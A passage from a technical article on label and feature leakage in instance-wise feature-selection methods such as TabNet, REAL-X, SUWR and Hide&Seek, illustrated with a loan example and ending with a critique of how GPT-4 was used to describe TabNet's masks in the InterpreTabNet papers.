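for selections that occur with a probability above zero. In statistical terms, the label and the choice are dependent given the chosen values. Among all patients who are 175 centimetres tall, few have pneumonia. Among those for whom the selector chose height, most do.

Their example, which can be calculated exactly, uses three fair coins, $a$, $b$ and $c$, each of which comes up 0 or 1. The label matches $a$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 1, and matches $b$ with probability 0.9 if $c$ is 0. The selector reads $c$ and shows $a$ if $c$ is 1 or $b$ if $c$ is 0, but never shows $c$ itself.

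Suppose it shows $a$, and $a$ is 1. For somebody who knows only this value, $c$ is equally likely to be 1 or 0. If it is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. If it is 0, the label depends on $b$, which has nothing to do with $a$, so the probability is 0.5. Together this gives

$$0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.5=0.7.$$

But the selector shows $a$ only when $c$ is 1, so someone who knows this rule can put the probability at 0.9 instead of 0.7. The extra 0.2 comes from $c$, which the explanation leaves out.

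Counting correct guesses would not reveal this leak. A person who doesn't know the rule and guesses that the label matches the visible coin is still right 90% of the time, because the selector always shows the right coin. The leak appears only in the probabilities, since the value alone justifies 70% confidence but the guesses are right 90% of the time.

A selector that showed $c$ along with the relevant coin would not leak, because anybody could work out its choice from the visible values. Those values would also justify the full 90%. A selector that always showed $a$ would not leak either, but its predictions would be worse.

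Puli and colleagues describe three patterns that meet their definition.

| Pattern | How the choice gives away the answer | Loan example |
|---|---|---|
| Position-based | An irrelevant feature stands for the prediction | Age means "60% risk" |
| Prediction-based | The selector makes a prediction, then shows a value that seems to support it | A missed payment "explains" a salaried person's default |
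| Marginal | The choice reveals a hidden control feature | Savings and missed payments mean "self-employed" |

Their example of the prediction-based pattern is a film review whose writer had a "terrible" day and thought the film was "not great". The selector predicts from the whole review that it is negative, then selects "terrible" because that word is the stronger sign of a bad review, even though here it describes the day. The same could happen to applicant C, who is salaried, earns 24,000 and has been in the job for a year. A selector could predict default from the income and the short time in the job, then select C's one missed payment because missed payments go with default in the table as a whole. This pattern is probably the hardest to notice, since a loan officer would find the explanation convincing.

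*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand, 2024) distinguishes label leakage, where the choice of features reveals the label, from feature leakage, where it reveals the values of hidden features. In the paper's example, two features are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the label is their sum.

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Label | What the predictor receives |
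|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | Feature 1 is 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Feature 2 is 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Feature 2 is 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | Nothing |

Each row looks different after masking, so the predictor can recover the label and both features, which means the example has both label leakage and feature leakage. The predictor receives only 0.75 features per row on average, although computing the sum of two independent numbers normally requires both.

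Oosterhuis and colleagues also proved a condition for having neither. The probability that the selector chooses a set may depend on the values in that set, but not on any hidden value or on the label. The coin selector violates this condition because changing $c$ from 1 to 0 changes the choice from $a$ to $b$, although $c$ is never visible.

This condition is stricter than the definition by Puli and colleagues. Suppose a fourth coin, unrelated to the label, decides whether the selector shows $a$ or $b$. The choice gives no information about the label, so their definition doesn't count it as leakage when $p$ describes the data. But if $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0, the prediction is 0.7 or 0.3 depending on the fourth coin, which is missing from the explanation. A researcher studying the data can ignore this, but it matters to an applicant who wants to know why the bank's model rejected them. The stricter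 condition is therefore better for explaining a model's decisions.

### Leakage in TabNet

Leakage doesn't require a separate selector, so TabNet's lack of one doesn't rule it out. Lyu (2025), in *Interpretability in Neural Information Retrieval*, groups TabNet with L2X and INVASE because its selecting and predicting parts train together, even though they belong to a single network. TabNet's masks are attention weights, which a network computes for each part of its input. Puli and colleagues also constructed a small attention network that predicts as well as possible, but an explanation that picks the feature with the highest weight never includes the control feature.

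A feature hidden by TabNet's first mask can still influence that mask, because all the mask's scores come from an unmasked first pass. Each score can therefore depend on every feature.

Applicant B's first mask gave age a weight of zero. Suppose B were 30 instead of 51, and this change caused the first pass to swap the scores for missed payments and savings.

| B's age | Scores (missed payments, savings, age) | Mask | Masked row |
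|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.2, −0.2, 0 |
| 30 | 0.8, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.8, −0.3, 0 |

The weight for age is zero both times, but the rest of the network receives different numbers and can make a different prediction. If the later masks also give age no weight, its aggregate importance is exactly zero at both ages. Age can then affect the prediction only through the masks, because multiplying by zero removes its value everywhere else.

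TabNet's soft masks could carry more information than a hard mask of the same size. A hard mask only shows which features it selects. When a soft mask selects two features, it also gives them weights of $w$ and $1-w$, and $w$ could encode the risk of default.

This argument from the architecture shows that TabNet can leak, but not that it does. The proofs by Jethani and colleagues don't apply directly to TabNet, because they depend on a penalty that rises with every selected feature. TabNet's entropy penalty is zero for a step that puts all its weight on employment, so training pushes TabNet much less than INVASE to leave out the control feature. But the penalty doesn't discourage TabNet from encoding the answer in its sequence of masks, and with six features, three single-feature masks in a row can form $6^3=216$ different sequences.

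TabNet seems to keep the control feature even when trained on far fewer than the 10 million rows used for the masks that Arık and Pfister published. When Oosterhuis and colleagues trained it on 10,000 rows, it selected the control feature, feature 11, in 99.7% of the rows of Syn4 and 98.9% of those of Syn5, compared with 56% and 40.7% for INVASE. TabNet was also less selective, since 29.5% of the features it selected in Syn4 were irrelevant, compared with 10.2% for INVASE. A less selective method is more likely to include the control feature.

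Oosterhuis and colleagues observed that TabNet usually selected feature 11 at one of the later steps. If the earlier masks already differ between the two kinds of row, the network would have used feature 11 to choose the other features before any mask showed it, and a person who reads the masks in order would misunderstand how the network works.

The most direct evidence comes from another experiment by Oosterhuis and colleagues. They built a table of ten features, each 0 or 1, arranged in five pairs. The label is the square of the number of pairs in which both features are 1. There are 1,024 possible rows, few enough to calculate the limit on how well any method without leakage could predict with a given number of features. TabNet, L2X and INVASE all beat this limit, and TabNet predicted every label correctly with only two features.

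Two values cannot be enough to determine the label. If both features of a pair are hidden, the pair could add 0 or 1 to the count, so a person would need at least five values, one from each pair, to be sure of the label. Reading one feature of each pair, and the other only if the first is 1, takes 7.5 features on average. TabNet's masks must therefore have carried the rest of the information, which they could easily do because the label has only six possible values.

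Leakage was easy in this experiment because Oosterhuis and colleagues trained and tested the methods on the same 1,024 rows. A code had to work only for rows the network had already processed many times, and it can fail on new ones. The researchers suspect this is one reason why methods that can leak did worse on Syn4 to Syn6, where the test rows were new. TabNet's AUROC on Syn4 was 0.789, compared with 0.818 for a predictor that received exactly the relevant features for each row. But TabNet also selected many irrelevant features there, which could explain the gap without leakage.

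Both experiments used artificial tables, and how much TabNet leaks on real loan data may depend on the data and the settings. Regardless, a weight of zero for age doesn't prove that age had no effect on B's prediction. The bank can look for an effect by entering several other ages for B and rerunning the whole network each time, so that the masks can change too.

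## Detecting and preventing leakage through the mask

A bank can test a selector for leakage by giving the masked rows to another model. If that model predicts default well, the chosen values appear to be enough, but the result depends on which model the bank uses. The predictor trained alongside the selector may have learned to predict default from which values are masked, rather than from the values shown. The bank's original network was trained on complete rows, so it may predict badly from masked rows even when the selection is good.

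### Why retraining can miss the code

ROAR ("remove and retrain"), which Hooker and colleagues introduced in 2019, trains a new model on masked rows so that the test rows resemble the training rows. Jethani and colleagues object that the new model can learn the code in the mask as easily as the old one did. In the pneumonia example, it would soon learn that a visible height means pneumonia.

The test can also be done in reverse, by removing the selected features and training the new model on the rest. If the new model predicts no better than chance, the selection is supposed to have contained everything useful. Puli and colleagues describe ROAR in this form and prove that it fails too. Their proof uses the three coins, where the label usually matches $a$ if $c$ is 1 and $b$ if $c$ is 0. The leaking selector shows only $a$ in the first case and only $b$ in the second. When $c$ is 1, the new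 model is left with $b$ and $c$. In that case $b$ is unrelated to the label, and $c$ only determines which coin the label usually matches, so the new model can predict no better than chance. ROAR therefore gives the selector the best possible score, although $c$ never appears in an explanation.

### A checking model trained on random masks

EVAL-X, the checking model that exposed L2X's code on the digits, trains on masks that have nothing to do with the row. For each feature, a fair coin toss decides whether the model receives the value. In symbols, training maximises

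$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\;\mathbb{E}_{r}\big[\log p_\eta(y\mid x\odot r)\big],$$

where $r$ is the random mask and $p_\eta$ the checking model. Age is visible equally often for people who default and people who repay, so the mask contains no code to learn. Jethani and colleagues proved that a perfectly trained model of this kind gives $p(y\mid x_S)$ for every set $S$, which is the probability that the chosen values justify by themselves.

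In practice, one network has to learn to predict from every subset of features. On Syn4 to Syn6, Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with their 2,048 separate models, one per subset. EVAL-X gave lower AUROCs throughout, by at most 0.027. They say the trend among the methods stayed the same, but on Syn4 EVAL-X put L2X slightly ahead of INVASE instead of behind it.

A table with only eleven features is also an easy case. With 100 features, a random mask shows about 50 of them, and it shows five or fewer only about once in $10^{22}$ draws. In practice, the checking model is therefore never trained on the short lists that people want as explanations.

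A badly trained checking model can even give a high score to a useless selection. In an example by Puli and colleagues, the label depends on two features, and two others are pure noise. Suppose the checking model wrongly predicts 1 whenever only the first noise feature is visible, and 0 whenever only the second is. A selector that shows the first noise feature for label 1 and the second for label 0 then gets a perfect score.

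Puli and colleagues proved that a selection with the highest possible EVAL-X score does not leak. To reach that score, the chosen values must give the same probabilities as the whole row, so knowing which features were chosen adds no further information. But this may take more features than the user allows, and then the proof does not apply, even with a perfect checking model. The scores below are average log-likelihoods for the coins, with a perfect checking model.

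| What the selector shows | Leaks | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| $c$ and the coin that matters | no | −0.33 |
| Only the coin that matters | yes | −0.44 |
| Always $a$ | no | −0.61 |
| Always $c$ | no | −0.69 |

If the selector can reveal only one coin, the leaking selection is the best one. The leaking selection also beats the first row when the penalty per feature is above about 0.12. Nearly every selector has a limit or a penalty, so the guarantee rarely applies to the selections people use.

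Puli and colleagues also found that several leaking selections matched the best possible score when evaluated by accuracy or AUROC instead of log-likelihood. Most published EVAL-X results use accuracy or AUROC, which can detect a crude code like L2X's single pixel but may miss a hidden control feature.

### A penalty for choices that depend on the label

STRIPE-X, which Puli and colleagues propose as a remedy, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score:

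$$\text{STRIPE-X}=\text{EVAL-X}-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[I(E_S;\,y\mid x_S)\big].$$

The indicator $E_S$ is 1 if the selector chose the set $S$ and 0 otherwise, and $I$ is the mutual information between $E_S$ and the label, given the values of the features in $S$. $I$ is zero exactly when the selector doesn't leak. The user sets the weight $\alpha$.

A second network estimates the penalty by predicting from the visible values whether the selector would have chosen this set of features. It makes one prediction with the label and one without. If the label changes the prediction, the choice and the label are connected in a way that the visible values don't explain.

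The mutual information is about 0.10 for the selector that shows only the coin that matters. With $\alpha=20$, the value used in all the experiments, the penalty lowers that selector's score from −0.44 to about −2.5. The other three selectors in the table have a penalty of zero, so their scores don't change.

A selection that doesn't leak can never score below a model that uses only the frequency of each label. For two equally common labels, that floor is −0.69, so any lower score means the selection leaks. Puli and colleagues proved that with a large enough $\alpha$, any selection that leaks scores below any that doesn't. The $\alpha$ required depends on the selector and is very large when the leak is slight, so a selector that scores above the floor may still leak.

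The three scores were tested on pictures made of four quarters, two with a colour and two with a photograph of a cat or dog. The colour determines which photograph sets the label. Higher scores are better in every column.

| What the selector shows | Leaks | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph that matters | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the lower photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
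| Only the photograph that matters | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The quarter that best supports the prediction | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| One of two colour quarters, as a code | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |

ROAR gives two leaking selections the same score as the best one. EVAL-X ranks both above the selector that always shows the lower photograph. Only STRIPE-X ranks all three leaking selections at the bottom.

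The margin for the third row is uncomfortably small. The penalty there would be about 4.3 with perfect networks, but it was only 0.46. The networks probably had trouble telling cats from dogs in quarters of 32 by 32 pixels, since the best selection would otherwise have had an EVAL-X score near 0 instead of −0.34. STRIPE-X can thus badly underestimate a leak when its networks predict poorly, and many real tables, such as loan records, are hard to predict. Training and evaluation took only 20 minutes on one graphics processor, though each new selector needs its own second network.

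### REAL-X: a predictor that cannot learn the code

Jethani and colleagues also used random masks to prevent leakage. Their method, REAL-X, trains its predictor like EVAL-X, on masks set by coin tosses instead of the selector's masks. The selector learns to choose a small number of features from which this predictor can predict well. If it selected age as a code for "60% risk", the predictor would treat age as an ordinary value, so the code would not improve the prediction. The bank can train the two networks at the same time or train the predictor first, with similar results.

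REAL-X selected the control feature in every row of Syn4 to Syn6, where L2X and INVASE usually missed it. On Syn4 it found 98.4% of the relevant features, but 10.7% of the features it selected were irrelevant, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Jethani and colleagues attribute this to requiring the predictor to work with random selections.

On the handwritten digits, REAL-X classified 93.8% of the images correctly, and EVAL-X classified 86.7% correctly from the same pixels. For the jointly trained comparison method, which shares REAL-X's gradient technique and penalty, switching to EVAL-X lowered accuracy from 92.8% to 56.9%. The random masks must therefore account for most of the difference. This test is biased toward REAL-X, because its selector was trained with a predictor of exactly the same kind as EVAL-X. The radiologists' rankings of the 50 chest X-rays are better evidence. The two radiologists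 gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 out of four, and the next method averaged 2.29.

Researchers disagree about whether REAL-X leaks. Ellinson and colleagues list it among the methods that avoid leakage, but Oosterhuis and colleagues found that both REAL-X and TabNet exceeded the limit for methods without leakage on a table of 1,024 rows. When Puli and colleagues allowed REAL-X to show only a quarter of each picture, it always showed the photograph that mattered and never the colour.

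The two sides mean different things by leakage. REAL-X's predictor can't use a code in the mask, but its selector still receives the whole row and can choose which true values to show. Take the earlier table in which the label is the sum of two features that are each 0 or 1. A predictor trained independently of the selector's rule predicts 1 if both features are hidden, 1.5 if shown a single 1, and 0.5 if shown a single 0. Suppose the selector hides both features when the sum is 1 and shows one of them otherwise. The average squared error is then 0.125, with an average of half a feature shown per row. Always showing the first feature gives an error of 0.25 with one feature per row. The selector's predictions are better because the hidden values influence which features it shows, even though the predictor never learned a code.

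REAL-X is therefore a good way to find control features if the limit on features leaves room for them. But it doesn't guarantee that B's age had no influence.

### SUWR: revealing features one at a time

Oosterhuis and colleagues designed a selector that doesn't see the whole row before choosing features. Their method, SUWR ("sequential unmasking without reversion"), starts with every feature hidden. At each step, the selector uses only the values revealed so far to decide whether to stop or which feature to reveal next. It can't hide a feature once it has revealed it. When it stops, the predictor receives only the revealed values.

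For the loan table, a trained SUWR might work as follows.

| Step | Applicant B | Applicant A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reveal employment: self-employed | Reveal employment: salaried |
| 2 | Reveal missed payments: 3 | Reveal income: 52,000 |
| 3 | Reveal savings: 1,500 | Reveal years in job: 6 |
| 4 | Stop and predict | Stop and predict |

Changing B's age would not affect this process, because no step uses it. Employment appears in both lists because SUWR has to reveal it before it can treat salaried and self-employed people differently.

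The design follows from the condition that Oosterhuis and colleagues proved for having neither label leakage nor feature leakage. In symbols, it is

$$p(S\mid x,y)=p(S\mid x_S),$$

meaning that the probability of choosing $S$ depends only on the values in $S$.

This is harder to arrange than it looks. Even if a selector scores each possible set using only the values in that set, it has to divide each score by the sum of all the scores to get probabilities, and that sum depends on the entire row.

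SUWR avoids the problem by basing every decision only on features it has already revealed, all of which end up in $S$. The first decision is the same for everybody, the second depends only on the value of the first feature, and so on. This works only because SUWR can't hide a feature again after revealing it. If it could reveal B's age, use it to choose the next feature and then hide it, age would influence the choice without appearing in $S$.

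SUWR's first step is the same for every row, so if it may reveal only one coin in the three-coin example, it can't use $c$ to choose that coin. Its best score is then −0.61, compared with −0.44 for the leaking selector. Oosterhuis and colleagues showed that this is unavoidable when every combination of values is possible, because any method that selects a single feature without leakage must then choose that feature without using the row's values. If SUWR may reveal two coins, it can reveal $c$ and then the coin that matters, which gives the full −0.33.

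They also conjecture that SUWR can reproduce every leak-free selection when all combinations of column values are possible, but their proof is incomplete. Their counterexample for other tables has three columns, exactly one of which is 1 in each row. A selector can show just the column containing the 1 without leaking, whereas SUWR might reveal a 0 first. Programs often store a category such as marital status this way, so SUWR would work better if it revealed such columns together.

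On the 1,024-row table, SUWR came close to the limit without exceeding it. It also predicted better than the other methods on new rows. The next table gives its results on Syn4, where the last line is for a predictor that receives exactly the relevant features.

| Method | Control feature selected | Relevant features found | Irrelevant share of selection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 100% | 99.9% | 41.9% | 0.748 |
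| TabNet | 99.7% | 91.5% | 29.5% | 0.789 |
| SUWR | 100% | 98.0% | 20.0% | 0.810 |
| Correct selection | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0.818 |

Results on Syn5 and Syn6 were similar, with SUWR within 0.007 of the correct selection on both. REAL-X's 41.9% is far above the 10.7% that Jethani and colleagues measured on the same kind of table, so its selectivity seems to vary a lot between implementations.

The user-set maximum helped SUWR in this test. For Syn4 it was five features, the true number in half of the rows. The other half have three relevant features, so a method that always selects five, including all the relevant ones, would have 40% irrelevant features in those rows and 20% overall, which is exactly SUWR's figure. SUWR therefore probably selected five features in almost every row, and it might have selected more irrelevant ones with a higher limit.

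The order of the steps is useful in itself. SUWR revealed the control feature first, whereas TabNet usually selected it late. For pictures of clothing, Oosterhuis and colleagues showed the predicted probabilities after each step, so a reader can see how each new patch changed the prediction. A loan officer could likewise see how much B's predicted risk rose when SUWR revealed the three missed payments.

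SUWR's main drawback is computation, because it runs the selector once per step. Three or four steps take little compute, but selecting 50 features takes 50 runs unless the selector reveals several at a time. Training is also harder with many columns because SUWR, like INVASE, learns from random trials.

### Hide&Seek: random values in place of zeros

Ellinson and colleagues kept joint training and changed what the predictor receives for a hidden feature. They first proved a more general version of the theorem about control features. It applies when the label depends only on which group a feature's value falls into, such as salaried or self-employed, and the program replaces hidden values with a fixed number. The selector can then hide employment for every salaried person, and the predictor can treat the fixed number as "salaried". As before, training favours the omission because it uses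 one fewer feature without making the prediction worse.

If 80% of the applicants are salaried, employment can be missing from 80% of the explanations. In general, joint training can omit the feature for at least as many rows as the largest group contains. For feature 11 in Syn4 to Syn6, the largest group is half of the rows, and INVASE missed the feature in about half. Unlike the theorem by Jethani and colleagues, this one doesn't require the two groups to use different features.

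Their method, Hide&Seek, replaces hidden values with random draws from the same column. The predictor receives

$$z_j=m_j\,x_j+(1-m_j)\,\hat{x}_j,$$

where $m_j$ is a mask weight between 0 and 1 and $\hat{x}_j$ is the value of a randomly chosen row. Suppose the mask gives B's savings of 1,500 a weight of 0.2, and the random draw is 9,000. The predictor then receives $0.2\times1{,}500+0.8\times9{,}000=7{,}500$. It can't recover the 1,500 by multiplying, because it doesn't know the draw. Ellinson and colleagues compare the weight to a dimmer that replaces an on/off switch. Gradients pass through it, so selector and predictor can train together by ordinary methods.

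The penalty on large masks starts near zero and grows with the square of the training time, which lets the predictor learn before features start to disappear. With this schedule, Hide&Seek found an average of 97.7% of the relevant features over the six artificial tables, compared with 78.4% when the penalty grew in proportion to time.

Ellinson and colleagues argue that leakage is impossible in an idealised version with hard masks and replacement values sampled conditional on the visible ones. They reason that the altered rows would have the same distribution as real rows, so the predictor could not tell which values were replaced. However, the distributions may differ because the selector's choice depends on the row.

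Suppose the label equals the result of a fair coin toss, and the selector shows the result when it is 1 and replaces it with a new random toss when it is 0. The predictor then receives a 1 in 75% of the rows instead of 50%. It receives a 0 only when the selector hid the original result, so a 0 always means that the label is 0. Ellinson and colleagues acknowledge the same problem for a related way of generating replacement values.

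The example also suggests why Hide&Seek works well in practice. Replacing the coin reduces the number of selected features by 0.5 per row on average, but it misleads the predictor in a quarter of the rows and lowers the average log-likelihood by 0.48. With a fixed replacement value, the same trick doesn't lower the log-likelihood. Random values therefore penalize leakage but don't make it impossible.

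In the median of 20 runs, Hide&Seek found between 97% and 100% of the relevant features in each of the six tables, and at most 4% of the features it selected were irrelevant. It selected the control feature in a median of 100% of the rows. This rate stayed above 99% when all the features were correlated, even at a correlation of 0.9, and the method was also fast.

| Method | Time for training and explaining 10,000 rows each | Parameters |
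|---|---|---|
| Hide&Seek | 5 seconds | about 3,000 |
| REAL-X | 1 minute 16 seconds | about 57,000 |
| INVASE | 1 hour 19 minutes | about 100,000 |

Performance fell on the credit-card table, which has real columns and, in this test, artificial labels generated with the Syn4 formula. Hide&Seek selected 87% of the relevant features, and 34% of the features it selected were irrelevant. REAL-X selected 63% of the relevant features, with 35% of its selection irrelevant. When predicting the cardholders' real defaults, Hide&Seek had an AUROC of 0.770, INVASE 0.771 and REAL-X 0.756, so guarding against leakage barely reduced Hide&Seek's accuracy.

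A bank should still be careful with the resulting list. It contains only features with a weight above 0.5, but a feature with a weight of 0.4 also reaches the predictor, mixed with noise. Other kinds of leakage can also occur even when the control feature is selected often. Ellinson and colleagues did not compare Hide&Seek with SUWR.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What its design or proof guarantees | Under which conditions | Main cost |
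|---|---|---|---|
| EVAL-X | A selection with the highest possible score doesn't leak | Exact checking model, no limit on features | One extra network |
| STRIPE-X | Leaking selections score below all others | Exact networks, large enough penalty | A further network for each selector |
| REAL-X | The predictor can't learn a code from the masks | Predictor trains only on random masks | More irrelevant features, somewhat weaker predictions |
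| Hide&Seek | Nothing firm for the version in use | Even the idealised argument has a gap | Little, in the published tests |
| SUWR | No hidden value affects the choice or the prediction | None beyond following the procedure | One selector run per step, same first feature for everybody |

SUWR's guarantee is the only one in the table that holds even if the model is badly trained. A poorly trained SUWR may reveal useless features and predict badly, but B's age still can't affect the result unless it is on the list. This makes SUWR the best choice for explaining decisions to applicants, as long as the bank uses SUWR itself to make them. If the bank trained SUWR to imitate an existing network, the guarantee would apply to SUWR's predictions but not to the network's.

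An economist who wants to know which features matter for default has less need for a guarantee. Hide&Seek is fast enough to run many times, and it has performed very well on control features.

### What TabNet would have to change

TabNet looks close to SUWR because it already works in steps. The differences between them can be inferred from their designs, but no experiment has confirmed the following changes.

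To prevent leakage through the mask, TabNet would have to drop its unmasked first pass. It would instead compute its first mask from learned constants, making that mask the same for every row. Every later mask would then depend only on features that earlier masks had let through.

The explanation would have to list every feature with a nonzero weight at any step. Aggregate importance wouldn't be enough, because it can be zero for a feature that only helped to choose the next mask. The masks would also need sparsemax, since softmax gives every feature a nonzero weight at the first step. Fractional weights would be acceptable under these rules, because a weight of 0.3 could carry information only about the values of features already on the list.

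Training would need two further changes. TabNet penalizes each mask separately, so a new penalty would have to count all the features revealed for a row. Because the first mask would be the same for all rows, a feature that dropped out of it would get no gradient from any row and couldn't return, a problem the present TabNet mostly avoids. Adding noise to the scores, as LSPIN does, might solve this.

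The effect on accuracy is hard to predict. SUWR's results on Syn4 to Syn6 suggest that a network doesn't need to see the whole row first when one control feature determines which others matter. In a table where many features jointly determine what matters, the modified TabNet would have to reveal them all, and its lists of selected features could become long.

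## Turning masks into sentences with a language model

TabNet produces one mask per decision step, and a loan officer has to work out what the masks mean together. Jacob Si and colleagues developed *InterpreTabNet* to make this easier. They changed TabNet to make its masks easier to read, and they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to describe the masks in sentences. (Wa and colleagues' network of the same name is unrelated.) In the 2023 abstract, Si and colleagues described GPT-4 as automating the interpretation, but in the 2024 abstract they described it as only assisting.

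### Masks tuned to be readable

At each step, InterpreTabNet draws a feature at random for each row, using the same Gumbel-Softmax technique as L2X. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y\mid z,x)\big]-\sum_i D_{KL}(q_i\,\|\,p_i)+r_M\sum_{i\neq j}D_{KL}(q_i\,\|\,q_j),$$

where $z$ stands for all the masks of a row and $q_i$ for the probabilities from which the mask at step $i$ comes. The first term rewards good predictions. The second keeps $q_i$ close to $p_i$, the probabilities that the network would use without knowing the label. (In this formula $q_i$ may depend on the label, which would be a direct route for leakage, although Si and colleagues describe a sampling process that uses only the row.)

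The third term, which is new, uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, to reward the network when its steps choose different features. In a table with three features, the divergence is 0 if two steps both use the probabilities $(0.8, 0.1, 0.1)$, and 1.46 if the second step uses $(0.1, 0.8, 0.1)$ instead. The divergence rises to 4.45 for $(0.98, 0.01, 0.01)$ and $(0.01, 0.98, 0.01)$, and it has no upper limit. The term therefore rewards the network for concentrating each mask on one feature and choosing a different feature at every step.

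But different masks don't necessarily make a short explanation. If missed payments alone were enough to decide a case, the shortest explanation would use them at all four steps, but the third term rewards the network for adding three more features. Si and colleagues raise this objection and answer that an ordinary TabNet with only two steps used every feature, whereas their network highlighted a few. Their masks are sparser, but this doesn't prove that the extra features contribute to the prediction.

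The weight $r_M$ controls how strongly training pushes the masks apart. To set it, Si and colleagues retrain the network with increasingly large values (0, 10, 100 and so on) and check whether the masks are readable. By default, a mask passes if two or three features each capture a set share of its total weight, around 20% to 25%. Once enough masks have passed, the program picks the value with the best accuracy among those that met the criteria, and can then search more finely around it.

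This procedure doesn't check whether the highlighted features are the right ones, and it fixes in advance roughly how many should stand out. In the mushroom table, odour alone is nearly enough, but a step that relied only on odour for every mushroom would fail the test because only one feature would stand out. Finding two or three clear features in each mask therefore reflects the researchers' search criterion more than the data.

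Si and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy over 20 runs. The last column below is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the public dataset.

| Table | InterpreTabNet | TabNet | Best other model | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Census Income | 87.42% | 85.55% | 86.60% | 75.9% |
| Forest type | 94.75% | 94.18% | 92.30% | 48.8% |
| Poker hands | 99.50% | 99.00% | 99.81% | 50.1% |
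| Mushrooms | 96.62% | 99.94% | 100.00% | 51.8% |
| Phone customers who leave | 72.96% | 76.22% | 77.86% | 73.5% |
| Diabetes readmissions | 55.37% | 56.91% | 61.44% | 53.9% |
| Higgs boson detection | 53.08% | 52.94% | 72.70% | 53.0% |

Making the masks readable did not reduce accuracy on the first three tables, and on the census data the network was nearly two percentage points more accurate than TabNet. On the mushroom data, the error rate rose from about one in 1,700 to one in 30, which is worse than a rule that uses odour alone. For the phone customers, Si and colleagues chose an $r_M$ of ten trillion, and the network did slightly worse than a program that always predicts that the customer will stay. With a weight that large, the labels may hardly have influenced training.

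On the Higgs data, InterpreTabNet and the TabNet baseline did about as well as always giving the same answer. Arık and Pfister had reached 78.8% with TabNet on this task, so something probably went wrong in training. A mask from a network that has learned nothing about particle collisions can't explain how to recognise them. GPT-4 had no way to detect this and generated an explanation that the classification relies heavily on energy measurements, momentum and particle properties.

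The paper also offers a picture as evidence that the masks find the right features. Si and colleagues label the dataset Syn3 and say it depends on features 2 to 5, counting from zero. By the usual definitions, Syn2 depends on those features, and Syn3 depends on features 6 to 9. The AUROC printed with the picture, 0.899, is the one they report for Syn3. Either the label is wrong or the masks highlight four irrelevant features, so the picture can't show whether the masks find the right ones.

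### What GPT-4 received

The prompt for each table has the same structure. It starts with an instruction to analyse each mask and then all of them together, followed by a sentence or two about the dataset. Next comes a description of the masks, which for the census table amounts to this:

| Mask | Highlighted features |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 5 and 7: work class, marital status, relationship |
| 1 | 1 and 5: work class, marital status |
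| 2 | 8, 10 and 12: race, capital gain, hours per week |
| 3 | 1, 7 and 10: work class, relationship, capital gain |

The prompt ends with two worked examples from other tables, each with a description of the masks and a finished analysis for GPT-4 to imitate.

The only information GPT-4 received about the network was eleven highlighted entries in four short lists. It did not receive the network's weights, the numbers in the masks, the values of any row, or any predictions. Without predictions, it could not determine whether a highlighted feature raised or lowered the predicted income.

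The lists also no longer describe any one person. Each names the columns that somebody judged to stand out in a picture of 50 test rows. Si and colleagues report that in their network the masks for a given row don't overlap, so work class can have a high weight for a particular person at only one step. But the network can use it at different steps for different people, so it appears in three of the four lists. GPT-4 read the lists as a sequence and wrote that the last mask "revisited" work class, but if the masks don't overlap, that didn't happen for anyone. The summary therefore loses an advantage of instance-wise selection, which is that it gives applicant B an explanation of B's own case.

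### What GPT-4 wrote

The text for the census table is fluent and cautious in tone. Its statements have very different foundations.

| From GPT-4's text | Basis |
|---|---|
| Work class appears in masks 0, 1 and 3 | The lists |
| Capital gain is "directly related to financial health" | General knowledge |
| Mask 2 may point to "a relationship between longer working hours and higher income" | General knowledge, since the lists contain no directions |
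| Mask 1 may omit relationship because it correlates with marital status | A guess about the network's reasons |
| Race "might indicate underlying societal or economic factors at play" | General knowledge |
| The recurring features "play a pivotal role" in the prediction | An inference that mask weights don't justify |

Only the first row of the table purely describes the masks. The statement about working hours is probably true of the American population, and the network may well have learned it. But GPT-4 could have written the same sentence if the network had learned the opposite. GPT-4 presents both kinds of statement as findings about the model, so a reader can't tell them apart.

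GPT-4 also made mistakes that a reader can spot without knowing anything about the network. In the forest table, it wrote that soil type 34 appears in every step, although the list for the last mask contains only elevation and soil type 29. Si and colleagues then used this text as a worked example in the prompts for the other tables, so GPT-4 was given an analysis with a counting error as an example of a good answer. The texts for the census, forest and poker tables each served as examples for the other two, so at least one of them must have existed before the process began.

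The mushroom text shows how a misleading list of features leads to a misleading explanation. GPT-4 named bruises, odour and veil type as attributes that "play a crucial role" in telling edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. Veil type has the same value in all of the dataset's 8,124 rows, so it can't help tell them apart. Either the mask highlighted a useless column or somebody gave a highlighted column the wrong name, and the text would read the same in both cases.

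The poker prompt definitely contained wrong feature names. For the first mask, it lists feature 3 as the rank of card 2. The last mask also highlights feature 3, but its list of names omits the rank of card 2. GPT-4's response didn't mention this mismatch and concluded that card 3 has a "pivotal role" in determining the type of hand. Under the rules of poker that is false, because swapping two cards never changes the type. The network must also have used all five ranks, because it classified 99.5% of hands correctly, and without the rank of one card even the best possible classifier would get about a fifth of them wrong.

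A newer language model would probably count the masks correctly and might detect the problem with the cards. Anything it said about which way working hours affect the prediction would still be a guess, because that information isn't in the prompt.

### Two small surveys

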